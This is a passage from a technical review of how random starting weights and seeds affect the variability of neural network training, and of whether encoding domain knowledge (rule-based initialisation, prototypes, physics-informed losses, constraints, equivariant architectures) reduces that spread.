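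Luck on a small test set cannot explain the largest spreads. Independent errors could produce a spread of 16.67 points only on a test of nine questions or fewer. They could produce at most 3.0 points on the 277 test questions of RTE, where Dodge and colleagues found a spread of 6.9. But after Mosbach and colleagues fixed the training problems, a spread of 2.7 points remained, and luck on 278 questions could have caused about 2.4 of those points if their runs were calibrated.

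Picard concluded, with qualifications, that larger training sets combined with pretraining reduce the effect of the seed. The spread in accuracy between seeds fell from about 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 to 0.1 on ImageNet. But the ImageNet test set is five times as large, which alone would reduce the spread from independent errors by a factor of 2.2 if the same fraction of predictions changed between seeds.

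The same problem arises in medical imaging, where some groups of patients are small. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease, changing only the starting weights at the fine-tuning stage. The models' scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. However, there were only 287 of these images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set, and that difference alone could make the spread from independent errors 3.6 times as large. The increase in spread was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the small test set could explain that too. Stronger evidence of a real difference comes from two of the models, whose predicted probabilities were similarly reliable on familiar cameras but differed in reliability on the new one.

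For ten models that classify skin conditions, they used a better check, shuffling the skin-type labels among the test images to create random groups of the same sizes as the real ones. Accuracy varied more than chance would suggest for only one of the four skin types they report, with a p-value of 0.03. With four comparisons, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about 11% of the time.

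### Seeds that change the data

In many studies of small datasets, the seed also determines which examples the model learns from. *Beyond Accuracy* (Alhasson, Alharbi and Alluwimi, 2026) compared six methods of detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, in retinal photographs. For each of five seeds, it split every dataset again into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The smallest dataset has 101 images, which leaves about 20 for testing, so each image changes accuracy by five points. A model that is right 87% of the time would have scores with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points on random tests of 20 images, even if its weights never changed.

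Alhasson and colleagues say that variation between their seeds could come from the starting weights, sampling noise or differences between the splits. Their most accurate method gives features from a frozen neural network to a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees. Its results can still change with the seed, even though no network is trained from random weights.

*Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports that the spread of a small language model's results across seeds fell quickly as the training subset grew. However, the seed determined which examples were in the subset. Random subsets of a dataset become more alike as they grow, and are identical once they include the whole dataset, so the spread would fall even if the starting weights had no effect.

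In *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) propose a way to separate these effects. To study the starting weights, for example, they try ten sets of weights with everything else fixed and calculate the standard deviation of the scores. They repeat this for 100 combinations of the data split, the choice of labelled examples and the data order, and average the 100 standard deviations. They also calculate the standard deviation of the 100 mean scores, which reflects everything except the starting weights. They subtract this from the average and divide the difference by the overall spread. A result above zero is supposed to mean that the starting weights matter more than all the other factors combined.

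They found that in fine-tuning with 1,000 labelled examples, starting weights and data order mattered less when a task had more classes. But their score can mislead when factors interact, because it counts the combined effect once for each factor. Applied to Dodge and colleagues' figures for MRPC, the score is about 0.7 for starting weights and 0.6 for data order. These values would mean that each factor outweighs the other, which is impossible.

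### Changing only the amount of training data

Few experiments change only the number of training examples and repeat the training with many seeds. Those by Mosbach and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues come closest. Both used older language models and compared only two dataset sizes per task. Neither separated the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order. Almost all the weights came from pretraining, so the results are also weak evidence about networks that start entirely from random weights, where the linear calculation suggests that small datasets should matter most.

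A clearer test would train such networks on nested subsets of one dataset and score them on the same large test set. The starting weights would need their own seed. Each subset size would also need some runs with a fixed number of passes through the data and others with a fixed number of steps, because Mosbach and colleagues found that this choice can determine whether training on small datasets appears unstable.

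## The case for encoded knowledge: starting weights set from what is known

In the linear model with 100 weights, training on 20 examples leaves 80 directions at their starting values. Someone who knows roughly what the right weights are can start training there, using that knowledge to set the directions that the data don't determine. This could produce better models on average, shorten training or make runs agree more closely, but achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others.

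### What a better start can change

Suppose each starting weight is the sum of a fixed part, chosen from knowledge, and a random part with mean zero and variance s². Let D be the mean squared difference between the fixed parts and the right weights. If the training answers contain no errors, then for a new input of length 1 pointing in a random direction

expected squared error = (d − n)/d × (D + s²)

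The s² term still gives the variance between runs, and the D term is an error that every run shares. The table applies the formula to 100 weights, where the right weights have a mean square of 1.

| Start | Run-to-run spread, 20 examples | Squared error, 20 examples | Squared error, 90 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random around zero, s = 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| Random around zero, s = 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.100 |
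| Half the right weights, s = 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Half the right weights with the wrong sign, s = 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.80 | 0.225 |

Starting from a good guess at the weights cuts the error to a quarter of what the narrow random start gives, but the spread across runs is the same. The runs give similar results because the random part of the starting weights is small, and the results are just as similar when the guess is bad.

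Domain knowledge can help more when a network has separate basins of attraction, because it can start every run in a basin that leads to a good model. This is the best argument for a knowledge-based start. In the two-unit network, for example, choosing opposite signs for the starting weights removed every failure, which narrowing the random range would not do.

### From rules to a network

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a system that turns a set of logical rules into a network and then trains it on examples. The paper lists four faults of ordinary networks: the starting weights can greatly affect how well a network learns, training is slow, there is no general way to choose the architecture, and the result is hard to interpret.

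KBANN builds its network in seven steps:

1. Rewrite the rules so that each alternative way of reaching a conclusion has its own intermediate conclusion.
2. Create a unit for each conclusion and a connection for each condition, with weights that reproduce the rules.
3. Number each unit by the length of its longest path back to an input.
4. Add extra hidden units if the user asks for them.
5. Add inputs that the rules do not mention but an expert considers relevant.
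6. Connect every unit to all the units one level up, giving each new connection a weight of zero.
7. Add a small random number to every weight and bias.

The random numbers in the last step keep identical units from staying identical throughout training.

To translate a rule, KBANN gives each condition a weight of 4, or −4 if the rule requires the condition to be false. Towell and Shavlik chose 4 because it worked well in practice. The unit also has a bias, which here means a threshold that the weighted sum must exceed. For a rule with P positive conditions, the bias is (P − ½) × 4. The rule "A if B and C and not D" has two, so its bias is 6 and

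A = 1 / (1 + e^−(4B + 4C − 4D − 6))

If B and C are true and D is false, the exponent is −(8 − 6) = −2 and the output is 0.88. If all three are true, the sum is 4, so the exponent is 2 and the output is 0.12. The unit therefore follows the rule before any training. If the last step moved each weight and the bias by up to 0.01, the output of 0.88 would change by at most about 0.003.

A unit for alternatives, such as "A if B, or A if C", instead has a bias of 2, so that either condition can switch it on. The rewriting in the first step handles alternatives that have several conditions each. Suppose A follows from B and C together, or from D and E together. If all four conditions fed directly into one unit with a bias of 6, B and D together would also switch it on, which neither rule permits.

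Starting from rules creates a problem for training, because the network's outputs are near 0 or 1 even where the rules are wrong. With squared error, the gradient contains the factor a(1 − a), where a is the unit's output. This factor is close to zero for such outputs, so training corrects the mistakes slowly. Towell and Shavlik used cross-entropy loss instead, which removes the factor and so corrects them faster.

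### KBANN on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on two problems from molecular biology. The first problem was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that come before genes, in a set of 106 examples, half of them promoters. The rules came from the biological literature and, on their own, did not identify a single promoter. The second problem was to find the boundaries of the segments that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. This dataset had 3,190 examples, and the rules classified 61% correctly.

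On both the promoter and boundary problems, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points below that of an ordinary network when the training set was small. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and with the largest training sets KBANN's error rate was about four points lower on promoters but two points higher on boundaries. KBANN needed about 15 promoter examples to come within five points of the error it reached with 80, while the ordinary network needed more than 50.

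KBANN changes the architecture as well as the starting weights, so Towell and Shavlik ran a control. They copied each KBANN network and replaced the weights and biases set from the rules with random values between −0.5 and 0.5. The copies trained more slowly than the originals and made significantly more errors on promoters. They did no better than ordinary networks, so the architecture alone did not produce the improvement.

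In another control, Towell and Shavlik tested whether the rules help merely by identifying which inputs matter. They connected an ordinary network only to the inputs used in the rules, then gradually restored the missing connections. The best version, with 15% of them restored, performed better than a fully connected network but significantly worse than KBANN. They conclude that the weights and the architecture work together, with the weights picking out useful inputs and the architecture combining them into useful intermediate conclusions.

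### Faulty rules

Towell and Shavlik damaged the promoter rules in several ways to find out how accurate the rules need to be. KBANN still did better than an ordinary network when they added one irrelevant condition for every two original ones, or when they removed up to 10% of the rules. Adding random rules made little difference, because a rule with four random conditions matches only about one DNA sequence in 256. Reversing conditions did the most harm, and with 30% of them reversed, KBANN did worse than an ordinary network.

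The linear formula shows the same pattern, since a start that points in the wrong direction is worse than one with no knowledge. Von Rüden, Garcke and Bauckhage (2023) likewise propose a theoretical framework in which the distance between knowledge and data influences how much the knowledge can improve a model.

Training can also erase good rules. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* treats the starting weights as a boundary condition that affects performance only if the training procedure "remembers" it. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, would gradually remove KBANN's rules. Towell and Shavlik suggest an optional penalty that pulls each weight towards its starting value instead, but they did not use it in these experiments.

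### Did KBANN reduce the spread?

Towell and Shavlik trained every network in their main comparisons from ten sets of starting weights, enough for at least a rough estimate of the spread in results, but they report only averages. In their comparison with six other learning methods, they averaged the outputs of the ten networks before deciding on each answer. In their example, nine networks output 0.60 and one outputs 0.01. The average is 0.54, still above the threshold of 0.5, so the one low output has no effect on the reported error.

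The comparison of accuracy is fair because it averages ten networks for both KBANN and ordinary networks. But averaging removes much of the variation between runs, so if KBANN made single runs more reliable, the comparison would understate its advantage.

KBANN's runs start from nearly identical weights, but they may still produce different models, as Summers and Dinneen's one-bit changes did. Their networks were much larger than KBANN's, though, and small networks may magnify differences less. Towell and Shavlik's experiments provide good evidence that rules can improve average accuracy and shorten training, but no evidence that rules reduce the spread between runs.

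### Training on prototypes first

Rules are easy to convert into weights, but other kinds of knowledge are not. Von Rueden, Houben and colleagues (2022), in *Informed Pre-Training on Prior Knowledge*, avoid the conversion by turning knowledge into a few ideal examples, which they call prototypes. For traffic signs, they used the official symbols. For handwritten digits, they described each digit as a graph of points joined by lines and drew the graphs as images. For atmospheric carbon dioxide, they used data points computed from an equation.

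The network starts from random weights and trains on the prototypes until its loss is close to zero. It then starts training on real data with the resulting weights. Von Rueden and colleagues used either one prototype per class or 100 altered versions of it, such as rotated or rescaled copies. The table shows average accuracy and spread over ten runs with 100 versions per class.

| Task | Training images | Random start | Prototypes first |
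|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 74 | 16.6 ± 1.7 | 24.5 ± 6.6 |
| Traffic signs | 592 | 65.0 ± 2.5 | 76.0 ± 3.7 |
| Traffic signs | 4,710 | 59.0 ± 4.8 | 67.9 ± 5.9 |
| Traffic signs | 37,890 | 94.8 ± 0.5 | 95.5 ± 0.6 |
| Digits | 50 | 73.0 ± 3.0 | 77.6 ± 4.3 |
| Digits | 500 | 89.6 ± 1.1 | 91.8 ± 0.8 |
| Digits | 5,000 | 97.3 ± 0.2 | 97.2 ± 0.2 |
| Digits | 50,000 | 98.5 ± 0.1 | 98.7 ± 0.1 |

Accuracy on traffic signs is lower with 4,710 images than with 592 because the larger set contains fewer distinct scenes. It consists of sequences of 30 images of the same sign.

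Prototypes raised average accuracy by 8 to 11 points on the three smaller sets of traffic signs and made little difference on the full set. Too few training steps cannot explain this pattern, because von Rueden and colleagues made more passes through the smaller sets to keep the total amount of training similar. Extra training before the real data does not explain it either, because accuracy on the smallest set was only 17.7% when they replaced the prototypes with the same number of real images, altered in the same way.

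Prototypes also helped the networks trained on one collection of digits classify another, raising accuracy from 41.7% to 56.0% with 50 training images and from 71.9% to 76.4% with the full training set. So knowledge can help with unfamiliar data even when there are plenty of training examples.

However, the runs did not become more alike. The spread was larger with prototypes in nine of the 12 comparisons, counting those on the second collection of digits. Most of these differences could be chance, because with ten runs in each group, the standard deviations of the two groups must differ by a factor of about two to be statistically significant. Only the difference on the smallest set of traffic signs was that large, with the spread rising from 1.7 to 6.6 points. This may be because training makes good use of the prototypes in some runs but not in others.

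Each run also split the data differently into training and validation sets, so the spread doesn't come only from the starting weights. But the method still draws weights at random and only adds a stage of training afterward. Runs that have all learned the prototypes can still have very different weights.

### Calculating the weights directly

*A Comparative Analysis of a Neural Network with Calculated Weights* (Geidarov, 2022) sets the weights of a digit classifier by formula, using 30 sample digits. Each of the 870 units in the first layer compares two samples. The unit's weight for a pixel is the squared distance from that pixel to the nearest point of one sample, minus the squared distance to the nearest point of the other. The second layer has one unit per sample, which responds if that sample wins all 29 of its comparisons. The third layer combines the samples of each digit. Before any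 training, the network recognised 63% of the test images.

Geidarov then trained the network for three passes through the data and compared it with one of the same architecture that started from random weights.

| Training images | Calculated weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| 40,000 | 91.9% | 85.3% |
| 20,000 | 90.8% | 80.3% |

Training from calculated weights also took 34% to 38% less time. Geidarov concludes that networks with calculated weights are much more robust to smaller training sets, but the random network was a weak baseline. Its starting weights were drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. The network has 1,568 inputs, and each image switches on about half of them, so the sum that reaches a first-layer unit has a standard deviation of √(784/12), or about 8. The units use an S-shaped function that is nearly flat at that distance from zero. About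 65% of them would therefore start with less than a tenth of the maximum slope, which slows their learning. Glorot and Bengio's rule, published 12 years earlier, would have given the sum a standard deviation of 0.8.

The low test score of the network with random starting weights also partly reflects unfinished training. After three passes through the 20,000 training images, it had recognised only 85% of them.

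Geidarov reports only one run per setting, and the results for the network with random starting weights look erratic. After two passes, it scored 68.7% when trained on 40,000 images but 77.2% when trained on 20,000. With 20,000 images, it finished 10.5 points behind the network with calculated weights. Half of that gap came from the fours, of which it recognised only 36%, compared with 90% for the calculated network. Different random weights might have avoided this problem. If random weights often cause such problems, calculated weights would make training more reliable, but one run per setting is not enough to tell how often they do.

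The 30 sample digits came from the test set, which gave the calculated network a small unfair advantage. They make up only 0.3% of that set, so recognising them all could not account for the gaps in the table. The calculated weights beat this random start, but a well-chosen random scheme and longer training might remove much of the difference.

Hoffmann, Bartelt and Stuckenschmidt (2021), in *Knowledge Injection via ML-based Initialization of Neural Networks*, used Glorot and Bengio's rule as their baseline and found a much smaller gain in accuracy. They trained one network to convert a polynomial into starting weights for another, and tested it on 2,500 artificial problems, each with a polynomial that approximated the answer. The knowledge-based start mainly made training faster, reducing training time by 64% on average. It gave a more accurate network in 91% of the problems, but accuracy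 improved by only 2.7% on average. They trained one network per start on each problem, so they did not measure spread either.

### Starting from "no change"

Sometimes researchers know in advance that a network should change its input only slightly. *Eddeep* (Legouhy, Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to correct brain scans distorted by stray electrical currents in the scanner. The network compares a distorted image with a reference and outputs 16 numbers that describe the distortion and any head movement. If all 16 are zero, the image stays as it is. Because the corrections are usually small, training starts with these values near zero.

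Legouhy and colleagues trained the network with six random seeds. In every run the loss stayed at its initial level for a while and then dropped abruptly. The drop came after 4 to 12 passes through the data for five of the seeds, and after 47 for the sixth. All six runs reached nearly the same final loss, with a standard deviation of 0.44% of the average.

They suggest that the near-zero start caused the delay. The two-weight network from the discussion of learning rates shows how it could. Suppose the output is abx and the right answer for x = 1 is 1. When a and b are both close to zero, they change at the rates

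da/dt ≈ 2b and db/dt ≈ 2a

so their sum grows in proportion to e^(2t), while their difference shrinks. If both start at 0.01, their average takes about ½ ln(1/0.01) = 2.3 units of time to approach 1. If they start at 0.01 and −0.0099, they almost cancel, and their average is only 0.00005. It then takes about ½ ln(1/0.00005) = 5.0 units, more than twice as long. Both runs end with a perfect model. A near-zero start can therefore make training time sensitive to the draw even when final quality is not.

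The delay matters if training time is limited. Legouhy and colleagues trained for 200 passes, which took about 13.5 hours, so the run with the slowest seed made almost no progress for about three hours. If they had stopped after 40 passes, one run in six would have counted as a failure.

Legouhy and colleagues tried only starts near "no change", so the close agreement in final loss may not come from starting there. The network can correct an image only through 16 numbers, which might have led all six runs to similar solutions from any reasonable start.

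### Starting from the right answer

The most favourable test of a knowledge-based start would use perfect knowledge. Liu, Cai and Li (2024), in *Representation-Enhanced Neural Knowledge Integration with Application to Large-Scale Medical Ontology Learning*, could do this because they simulated their data. They gave each of 500 items 20 numbers, called its embedding, and used the embeddings to calculate a score for the relation between any two items. They then added noise to the scores and trained a network to predict them. The network had to learn both the 10,000 numbers in the embeddings and how to combine them.

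One experiment compared random starting embeddings with the true ones, using ten runs for each condition. When there were far fewer samples than weights, starting from the true embeddings gave lower error on new data. Starting from the true embeddings plus equally strong noise also helped. This fits the linear formula, because the mean squared difference from the true values is 2 for an unrelated random start and 1 for the noisy start.

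When there were many more samples than weights, starting from the true embeddings gave about the same error as starting from random ones. The training scores contained noise, so even a network that began with the right embeddings would move away from them to fit it.

Liu and colleagues plot the standard deviation over the ten runs, but their conclusions concern average error, so the experiment did not test whether true embeddings make runs agree. In another condition, they started the embeddings at their true values and kept them fixed throughout training. With many samples, this gave much lower error than either of the other starts, so perfect knowledge still helped when data was plentiful, but only when training could not change the embeddings.

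## The case for encoded knowledge: constraints in the loss, the architecture and the data

With plentiful data, the true embeddings helped Liu and colleagues' network only when training could not change them. Constraints can likewise keep many kinds of knowledge in force throughout training, either because the network cannot violate them or because violations increase the loss.

### What a constraint does to the spread

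In the linear model with two weights, runs ended at different weights because the single training example requires only that the weights sum to 2. Suppose we also know that the two inputs matter equally, and so require w₁ = w₂. Only the weights (1, 1) satisfy both the example and the constraint, so every run ends there.

A linear constraint gives the exact value of some weighted sum of the weights, so it works like a training example with a perfectly accurate answer. If k correct constraints are independent of one another and of the n examples, training leaves only d − n − k directions untouched, and

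variance of a prediction across runs = s² × (d − n − k)/d

With 100 weights and 20 examples, 30 such constraints lower the variance from 0.80 s² to 0.50 s², and the standard deviation from 0.89 s to 0.71 s.

A constraint that the training data already imply does not reduce the dependence on starting weights. In the two-weight model, the constraint w₁ + w₂ = 2 only repeats the training example, so runs with different starting weights still end at different weights.

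A wrong constraint reduces the spread just as much as a correct one. If the right weights are (2, 0), requiring w₁ = w₂ still sends every run to (1, 1). All the runs then predict 0 for an input of (1, −1), where the right answer is 2.

The table applies this to 100 weights and 20 examples without errors. The random starting weights have s = 0.5, and the correct weights have a mean square of 1. For simplicity, each constraint's direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the others and to the training inputs.

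| Constraints | Run-to-run spread | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 30, all correct | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 30, each off by 1 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| 30, each off by 2 | 0.35 | 1.83 |

A better starting guess lowered the error but did not change the spread, whereas correct constraints lower both. Slightly wrong constraints also help here, because the random start would be even further from correct.

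Correct constraints can increase the error if the training answers are noisy, because they leave fewer directions over which to spread the noise. For normally distributed inputs, noise of variance σ² adds σ² × n/(d − k − n − 1) to the expected squared error, where n is the number of examples, d the number of dimensions and k the number of constraints. With 60 examples and 100 dimensions, 30 correct constraints raise this term from 1.5σ² to 6.7σ². This increase outweighs the constraints' benefit once noise makes up more than about 7% of the variance in the answers.

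When the linear model has many more examples than weights, the starting weights no longer affect the trained model, but constraints can still help. *Effective Dimensionality as an Operator Invariant for Physics-Preserving Constraint Adaptation* (2026) shows mathematically that physics constraints lower the effective number of free directions in a network, and with it the variance of its predictions across different samples of training data, not across different starting weights. In the linear model with 1,000 examples, 30 constraints cut the error from noise by about a third, even though runs from different starting weights on the same dataset already agree perfectly.

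### From the linear model to networks

*Rethinking How to Leverage Cheap Physics for Data-Efficient Neural Operators* (2026) reaches a similar result for networks that train first on physical equations and then on a few solved examples. It approximates the physics loss by a quadratic function. Directions that the solved examples barely constrain keep most of their starting error, so physics training can help most there. Suppose the examples alone would leave 90% of the error in one direction, and physics training alone would leave 5%. Together they would leave 4.5%. If the physics didn't affect that direction, 90% would remain.

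Yang and Ren study very wide networks in *Informed Learning by Wide Neural Networks* (2022). Their loss is

loss = (1 − λ) × average error on the labels + λ × average disagreement with the knowledge

The second average can include inputs without labels, because the knowledge supplies an approximate answer for each. They prove that, with high probability, training brings the network's outputs close to an "effective label" that combines the true label with the approximate answer. With squared error, the effective label is a weighted average of the two. For example, if an input's label is 2, its approximate answer is 1 and the two have equal weight, the output approaches 1.5.

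Runs should therefore agree wherever the knowledge supplies an answer, even a poor one. Yang and Ren also show that reasonably good knowledge can replace some labelled examples. However, the proof requires enormously wide networks. It divides the inputs into small neighbourhoods, and even with one input variable, halving the size of these neighbourhoods multiplies the required width by about 33,000.

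For practical networks, it also matters whether the knowledge enters through the loss, the architecture or the data. In the two-unit network, forcing w₂ = −w₁ removed every failure, but a loss penalty for breaking the same symmetry removed none.

### Penalties for breaking a rule

Some knowledge concerns only the order of two answers. For example, water can hold more dissolved oxygen at higher pressure. Muralidhar, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Prior Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks*, turn such rules into a monotonicity penalty. For pairs of inputs with x₁ < x₂, where the second answer should be higher, it is

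penalty = Σ ReLU(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)

where ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the network's predictions. If the network predicts 8.0 at the lower pressure and 7.6 at the higher one, the penalty is 0.4. If it predicts 8.0 and 8.3, the penalty is zero. The program multiplies the penalty by a chosen strength and adds it to the ordinary loss.

An ordering rule narrows the range of possible solutions without fixing a direction in weight space completely. In the two-weight model, the prediction for (1, −1) is w₁ − w₂, which training on the single example never changes. Suppose we add a penalty whenever this prediction is lower than the one for (0, 0), which is always 0. The penalty has no effect on runs where the prediction starts above zero, and raises it to zero in the others. If the starting weights follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the prediction across runs falls from 1.41 s to 0.83 s.

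Muralidhar and colleagues report that their penalties improved performance by 19.5% on average, with gains from 4% to 42.7%. In one experiment, they penalized predictions more than one standard deviation from the average answer, and corrupted between 10% and 50% of the data so that the answers fell outside that range. But every answer in the test set lay inside the range, so the test could not show whether the penalty does harm when correct answers fall outside it. The reported gains also measure only prediction error, so they don't show whether repeated runs agreed more closely.

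### Physics-informed networks

A physics-informed network can learn the solution of an equation without any solved examples. Bahmani and Sun (2021), in *Training multi-objective/multi-task collocation physics-informed neural network…*, give a simple case whose solution is u = x + sin x, for x between −10 and 10. The solution satisfies u″ = −sin x, where u″ is the second derivative. If the values at both ends are known, the loss can be

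loss = average of (u″(xᵢ) + sin xᵢ)² + (u(−10) + 9.46)² + (u(10) − 9.46)²

where u is now the network's output and the average is over chosen points xᵢ. The first term measures how badly the network breaks the equation. The other two measure its error at the ends.

The equation alone has infinitely many solutions, because x + sin x + a + bx satisfies it for any a and b. Adding the two end values leaves only one solution, so in principle the result should not depend on the starting weights, but training can still fail to find that solution.

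Bahmani and Sun tested whether a rough solution would help. They trained a network with three hidden layers of ten units from ten different sets of starting weights, then repeated this with auxiliary data that gave approximate values of u at nine points. One version took the values from a coarse numerical solution, another added noise with a standard deviation of 2, and a third set all nine values to zero. The auxiliary data had full weight for the first 5,000 passes. The weight then halved every 200 passes, falling below 0.1% within another 2,000.

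They report that the coarse solution "considerably reduced" the failure rate, even when it was noisy. They do not claim this for the zeros. The best run with either version of the coarse solution had an error almost 1,000 times lower than that of the best run without auxiliary data.

This experiment directly tests the effect of starting weights because each trial used a new draw of them. But with only ten runs per version, even a fall from four failures to none could be chance (p = 0.09). The auxiliary data's influence also faded during training, so all versions finished training on essentially the same loss function. The rough solution therefore worked like the prototypes in von Rueden and colleagues' experiments, by giving the main training a better starting point.

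### Physics or solved examples?

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GA-VINO*, compared a physics-informed network with a purely data-driven one over several seeds. Both predict how plates with holes bend under a load. The physics-informed version minimises

energy = bending energy + shear energy − work done by the load

because a plate at rest takes the shape with the lowest total energy. The data-driven version has the same architecture but learns to match shapes calculated by a standard numerical solver.

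They trained each version with five seeds on two kinds of plate. The seed controlled the starting weights, the order of the training examples and the first point chosen when sampling each plate's outline. The data split stayed the same across seeds. The table gives the average percentage errors and their spread across runs.

| Plate and quantity | Physics-informed | Data-driven |
|---|---|---|
| One hole, deflection | 1.74 ± 0.16 | 1.48 ± 0.08 |
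| One hole, bending moments | 7.29 ± 0.47 | 11.47 ± 1.26 |
| One hole, shear forces | 14.89 ± 0.78 | 40.02 ± 6.61 |
| Two holes, deflection | 4.13 ± 0.40 | 4.28 ± 0.16 |
| Two holes, bending moments | 11.09 ± 0.57 | 19.25 ± 0.72 |
| Two holes, shear forces | 17.20 ± 1.15 | 59.97 ± 1.77 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that both versions vary little between seeds, and that the physics-informed version's better accuracy was not due to a lucky run. For moments and forces, the accuracy gaps are large enough to support the second conclusion.

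The physics-informed version did not consistently have the smaller spread, however. With five runs in each group, the groups' standard deviations must differ by a factor of about three for the difference to be statistically significant. On plates with one hole, the data-driven version's spread in shear forces was 8.5 times that of the physics-informed version, well past that threshold. On plates with two holes, none of the six error measures showed a significant difference, and the physics-informed version had the larger spread in four of them.

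The comparison also replaces solved examples with physics instead of adding physics to them, so it can't show how much the spread would fall if someone kept the same solved examples and added an energy term.

How the physics is written into the loss also matters. When Wang and colleagues penalised errors in the plate's differential equations instead of minimising energy, the error in deflection was 89%, compared with 100% for predicting no deflection.

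### Breast cancer subtypes

Anderson, Gadgil and colleagues (2021) make the most direct claim that encoded knowledge reduces variability, in *Reducing variability of breast cancer subtype predictors by grounding deep learning models*. They wanted their networks, which classify tumours into subtypes, to have less of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

They added distances between patients to the loss, calculated from a published breast cancer signature. The approach draws on neural graph machines, which use penalties of the form

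penalty = Σ (similarity of patients u and v) × (distance between the network's results for u and v)

so that patients who are alike according to the knowledge get similar results from the network. In *PUMP* (2023), Tang, Kressman and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, identify the knowledge as a three-gene model. The genes are ESR1, ERBB2 and AURKA.

Such a penalty can apply to many patients, but it imposes fewer independent constraints than there are distances. The dataset in *PUMP* has 2,133 patients and so about 2.3 million pairs, but with three gene values per patient, 6,393 numbers determine all the distances. The remaining constraints follow from these and would not reduce the spread any further.

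Anderson and colleagues report that the added knowledge made the predictors less variable and the biological pathways linked to their predictions more consistent. In their abstract, they give no figures for the reduction and don't say what changed between runs, so the abstract is not evidence about starting weights in particular. They also claim greater consistency there, not greater accuracy. Networks that all follow the three-gene model closely would agree even on patients for whom that model is wrong.

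### Sharing weights under a symmetry

Building knowledge into the architecture can guarantee that every run obeys it. Suppose a linear model scores images of 10 by 10 pixels, and the score must not change when an image is rotated by 90 degrees. Repeated rotation moves each pixel through four positions, so the weights at those four positions must be equal. The model then has 25 free weights instead of 100.

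If the shared weights have the usual starting variance, s², the prediction for an input of length 1 in a random direction has variance s² × (25 − n)/25. With 20 examples (n = 20), this is 0.20 s², compared with 0.80 s² for the ordinary model. It is four times the 0.05 s² that the constraint formula would give if the symmetry were counted as 75 constraints, because each random number now sets four weights, which quadruples the variance in the directions that remain.

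In other tasks, the output should change in a predictable way when the input turns. A network that guarantees this is called equivariant. Navarro and Wilkinson (2026), in *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter*, built such networks to measure how rod-shaped molecules line up in images of liquid crystals. Two numbers describe the alignment. If every molecule turns by an angle α, the pair of numbers must rotate by 2α, so a 90-degree turn reverses both signs. To ensure this, the weights W of each layer must satisfy

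W × (turned input) = turned version of (W × input)

which forces many of the weights to be equal. Navarro and Wilkinson built seven networks for increasingly fine rotations, from 4 to 256 steps in a full turn. The equivariant networks had consistently lower errors than ordinary ones with about the same number of weights, and finer rotations improved them further.

Scaife and Porter (2021), in *Fanaroff-Riley classification of radio galaxies using group-equivariant convolutional neural networks*, found that making a network equivariant to rotations and reflections modestly improved its classification of radio galaxies, which have no preferred orientation in the sky. These results concern accuracy, so they do not show that equivariant networks vary less between runs.

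If a classifier has an exact symmetry that makes it give an image and its rotated copy the same answer, two training runs that agree on the original must also agree on the copy. Churn on rotated images therefore equals churn on the originals. Ordinary networks trained only on upright images have no such guarantee, and could differ on rotated ones as McCoy and colleagues' language models did on unfamiliar sentences.

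### Symmetric and ordinary networks over several seeds

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) tested this on a task in which a program pushes a T-shaped block into position. It trained five pairs of networks, one symmetric and one ordinary in each pair, and measured how much worse each did at orientations absent from training. The symmetric networks lost only a little accuracy at those orientations, which the paper attributes to the program that plans the pushes. Each pair had its own data seed and optimisation seed, so the spread between pairs includes the effect of differences in the training data.

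*Learning Discrete Riemannian Metrics for Physical Fields with Cochain-Frame Equivariance* (2026) compares eight kinds of network on seven tasks involving physical fields. Each network was trained three times per task, with only the seed changed, and scored on how closely its predicted fields resembled the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. Two ordinary graph networks had the smallest and largest spreads in score across seeds, averaging 0.0003 and 0.008 over the seven tasks. Three networks with built-in geometric symmetries fell in between, at 0.002 to 0.006. The spread therefore seems to depend more on the other design differences between the two ordinary networks than on symmetry. The seed affected other random parts of training as well as the starting weights, and three runs give only a rough estimate of each spread.

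*A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (2024) reports similarly mixed results on digit recognition. On digits with arbitrary rotations and reflections, an ordinary network scored 0.474 with a spread of 0.037, while six fully or partly symmetric networks scored between 0.566 and 0.637 with smaller spreads of 0.007 to 0.030. On digits limited to quarter turns and reflections, the symmetric networks again scored higher, but the ordinary network's spread of 0.009 was among the smallest. The figures do not separate the effect of starting weights from other sources of variation.

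The same paper shows that assuming a symmetry the data lacks can reduce accuracy. Its method starts fully symmetric and can learn to relax the symmetry during training. On scans of lung nodules, where orientation matters little, it was the most accurate method, especially with small training sets. On scans of organs, where orientation does matter, an ordinary network was more accurate, again most clearly with small training sets, because training on so little data could not undo the wrong assumption.

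### Layers wired like biological pathways

Another way to build knowledge into the architecture is to leave out connections. *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* (Thapa, Kinali and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for molecular data, describes networks whose structure matches known biological interactions. One hidden unit might stand for a pathway, a set of molecules that act together in a cell, and receive input only from the genes in that pathway.

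Connecting each hidden unit only to the genes in one pathway can remove most of a layer's weights. The breast cancer dataset in *PUMP* has 19,084 gene measurements per patient, so connecting them all to 500 hidden units would take about 9.5 million weights. If each unit stands for a pathway with 50 genes, the layer needs only 25,000. Each missing connection constrains a weight to be zero. But 25,000 is still far more than the 2,133 patients, so the problem can remain underdetermined.

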